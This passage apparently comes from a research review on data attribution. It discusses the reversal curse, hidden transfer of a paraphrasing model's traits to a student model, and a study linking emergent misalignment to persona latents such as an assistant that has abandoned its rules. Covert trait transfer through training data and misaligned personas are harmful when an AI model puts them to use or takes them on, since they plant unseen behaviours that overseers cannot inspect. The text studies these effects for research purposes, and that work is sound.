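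For example, two hypothetical models could each be tested on ten facts, with three templates per fact. The first answers six facts correctly with every template and the other four with none, so it scores 60% both on average and under the stricter rule, which requires a correct answer with every template. The second answers nine facts correctly with two templates each and the tenth with none, so it also averages 60% but scores 0% under the stricter rule.

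The strict rule is a sensible test of whether a model has learned a fact, but it counts facts as lost too readily. If the filtered model fails with one template, the fact counts as lost, even if the model still answers correctly with the other two. The average for that fact would fall by only a third. Some of the 261 lost facts may therefore be ones that the model retains but can no longer answer correctly in every wording.

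Sindlinger and colleagues repeated their analysis with a minimum gap required between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers, and their conclusions held. A test for lost facts could also require the filtered model to fail with all three templates.

All three birthplace templates put the person before the place, so they don't test whether the model can name the person when the place comes first.

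### Facts learned in one order

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues tested that kind of reversal by fine-tuning language models on invented facts, such as that Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. The training data included several paraphrases of each fact, but for some facts the name always came before the description. Given the description of such a fact, the models were no more likely to produce the correct name than a random one, a failure the researchers named the reversal curse.

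This retraining result is consistent with the finding by Grosse and colleagues that a training sentence loses influence when its order is reversed. It also shows a limit of teaching facts through paraphrases. The paraphrases changed the words but kept the order, and the models learned the facts only in that order. However, models could work out the reverse when the fact was in the prompt, so the failure lies in what training stores in the weights.

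Later work changed the training data instead of the model. In 2024, Golovneva and colleagues trained models on the original text plus copies in reverse order, with names kept intact, which greatly reduced the failure. In 2025, Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write out inferences from the training texts, including reversed statements, and found that adding these to the fine-tuning data helped. Both results support the word-order explanation, because models improved when the training data included the missing order.

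Lampinen and colleagues use a language model to write new training text, as most large rewording experiments do. This introduces a risk that the checks on meaning don't cover.

### The rewriter leaves a trace

A language model that paraphrases training data may pass on its own traits to a model trained on the paraphrases, even if every paraphrase is faithful. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) tested this with two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a teacher and a student. The teacher was given a system prompt saying that it loved a particular animal, and it paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals. The student trained on 10,000 of these paraphrases and then answered 50 questions about its favourite animal, 200 times each.

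For comparison, another student trained on paraphrases of the same sentences written by a neutral teacher, which was the same model without the system prompt. The table shows how many percentage points more often the first student named the animal than this one did. For dolphins and eagles, the researchers also ran the test with sentences that criticised the animal.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Critical sentences |
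|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | Not tested |

The student's preference for dolphins rose almost as much after it trained on insults to dolphins as after it trained on unrelated sentences. The rise therefore can't have come from the meaning of the sentences, unless the paraphrases had softened the insults. Gisler and colleagues had a second model recheck the paraphrases, and it rejected only about 1 to 2% of those the first judge had accepted. They read the rejected paraphrases of critical sentences and found seven that softened or reversed the criticism of dolphins and two that did the same for eagles. They had no human ratings of the full set, so a subtler shift in meaning remains possible.

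Only two of the five animals showed a large effect. The confidence intervals account for variation between questions but not between training runs. The effects for elephants and wolves are statistically significant by that measure, but retraining with only the seed changed could shift the results by 2 or 3 points.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) replicated the transfer through paraphrases with a different model and animal. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a system prompt expressing a love of tigers and asked it to paraphrase Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses. A student model trained on the paraphrases also came to prefer tigers.

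They suggest that the system prompt shifts the teacher's activations in a roughly constant direction, which slightly changes its choice of words on every subject. In their account, the student learns a similar shift as it learns to predict those words, and this shift makes it favour tigers when someone asks about animals. In their main experiment, where the teacher wrote number sequences instead of paraphrases, reversing the student's shift along this single direction removed more than half of the acquired preference.

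Transfer also depends on the training method. Blank and colleagues found no transfer in three models when they updated all the weights. The preference transferred only with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and only with an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each parameter. A retraining check that uses LoRA to save computation may therefore be more likely to pass the rewriter's traits to the model than one that trains all the weights.

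### Human documents and model-written responses

A rewriter can also change an experiment's result by introducing a behaviour that the original texts don't produce. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the origins of emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow harmful material, such as subtly bad medical advice, also tends to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

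They first looked for sparse autoencoder latents that were more active in models fine-tuned on bad advice than in models fine-tuned on good advice. Some of these latents responded to personas, such as an assistant that has abandoned its rules. When they artificially raised the activation of one latent in a Gemma 3 27B model fine-tuned on good advice, 62% of the model's answers were misaligned. This showed that the latent could produce misaligned answers, but not which training texts had formed it.

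The researchers then ranked a million web documents by each latent's average activation over the document's words. Like the Vector Filter of Kowal and colleagues, this ranking doesn't estimate influence. The top documents for the strongest latent were largely about villains. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the top 1,000 documents for each of 23 latents, and the latent's activation rose, as expected, in 21 cases.

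They tested the effect on behaviour with documents for three of the latents. In one version, a language model cleaned up the human-written documents with instructions to preserve their content and tone, and another model wrote a matching prompt for each. In the second version, a model used each document only as a starting point for a new prompt and response. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B at the higher of the two learning rates that the versions have in common:

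| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written documents, cleaned up | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Model-written pairs based on the documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |

Vetter and colleagues conclude that human-written documents don't reliably induce misalignment, while model-written pairs with related content do. The difference is somewhat smaller than it looks, because incoherent answers can't count as misaligned. Among coherent answers, about 6.7% were misaligned after training on the human documents and about 11.5% after training on the model-written pairs. At the lower learning rate, the model-written pairs led to 2.1% misaligned answers, compared with 2.5% for the human documents.

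In a control experiment, model-written pairs based on random web documents produced 4.0% misaligned answers in Gemma 3, so the choice of documents accounts for about 6 of the 10 percentage points. The researchers write that the content of the chosen documents contributed the larger share of the effect. This is true for Gemma 3 but not for the smaller Gemma 2 9B at the same learning rate, where random documents produced 3.8% misaligned answers and the chosen ones 6.3%.

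The experiment doesn't show why the model-written pairs are effective. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that the reason could be the format, since a web page isn't written as an answer to a question, or the model's phrasing. The content may also differ. A model given a story about a villain may produce direct advice that the story never gave, in which case the two versions would not be paraphrases of each other. The study also used a fixed seed.

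### Having a neutral model paraphrase the data too

Every rewording experiment with a language model needs a control like Gisler and colleagues' neutral teacher. GPT-4.1 nano named dolphins in 31.8% of its answers before any training, 34.4% after training on the neutral teacher's paraphrases of the critical sentences, and about 52.5% after training on the dolphin-loving teacher's paraphrases. The effect is 20.7 points when measured against the untrained model, but 18.1 points when measured against the neutral student, because the second comparison removes whatever comes from the sentences, the paraphrasing and the fine-tuning in general.

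In an attribution experiment, the researcher wants to know whether a behaviour depends on the wording of the selected texts. If a model paraphrases only those texts, they lose their wording and gain the model's style at the same time. To separate the two changes, the same model should also paraphrase an equal number of random texts in another copy of the training data:

$$E=B_{\text{random reworded}}-B_{\text{selected reworded}}$$

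B is the strength of the behaviour after retraining, averaged over seeds. Suppose a model labels 90% of film reviews correctly when trained on the original data. Accuracy falls to 84% when the model is retrained with the selected reviews paraphrased, and to 88% when random reviews are paraphrased instead. Paraphrasing alone then accounts for 2 of the 6 points lost, and the selected wording for the other 4. The random reviews should resemble the selected ones in length and sentiment, so that paraphrasing is equally likely to introduce artefacts into both sets.

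A model without a system prompt still has the preferences it acquired in training, so it isn't entirely neutral. These preferences may cause no visible change if the paraphraser and the student are copies of the same model, but they could matter more if the paraphraser belongs to a different model family.

The size of that risk isn't clear. When Blank and colleagues compared two model families, a direction taken from one model mostly helped predict text by that same model, which suggests that hidden traits rarely transfer between families. But Gisler and colleagues cite an experiment in which traits did transfer between different models, through texts that kept some association with the trait. Repeating the check with paraphrasers from two families would show whether the result depends on the choice of paraphraser.

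People can also rewrite a sample of the texts. For the misalignment experiment, Vetter and colleagues suggest having people write prompts and responses based on the same documents. If these induced misalignment as strongly as the model-written pairs, the format or the more direct content would be enough to explain the effect. If they didn't, the model's phrasing would be the more likely cause.
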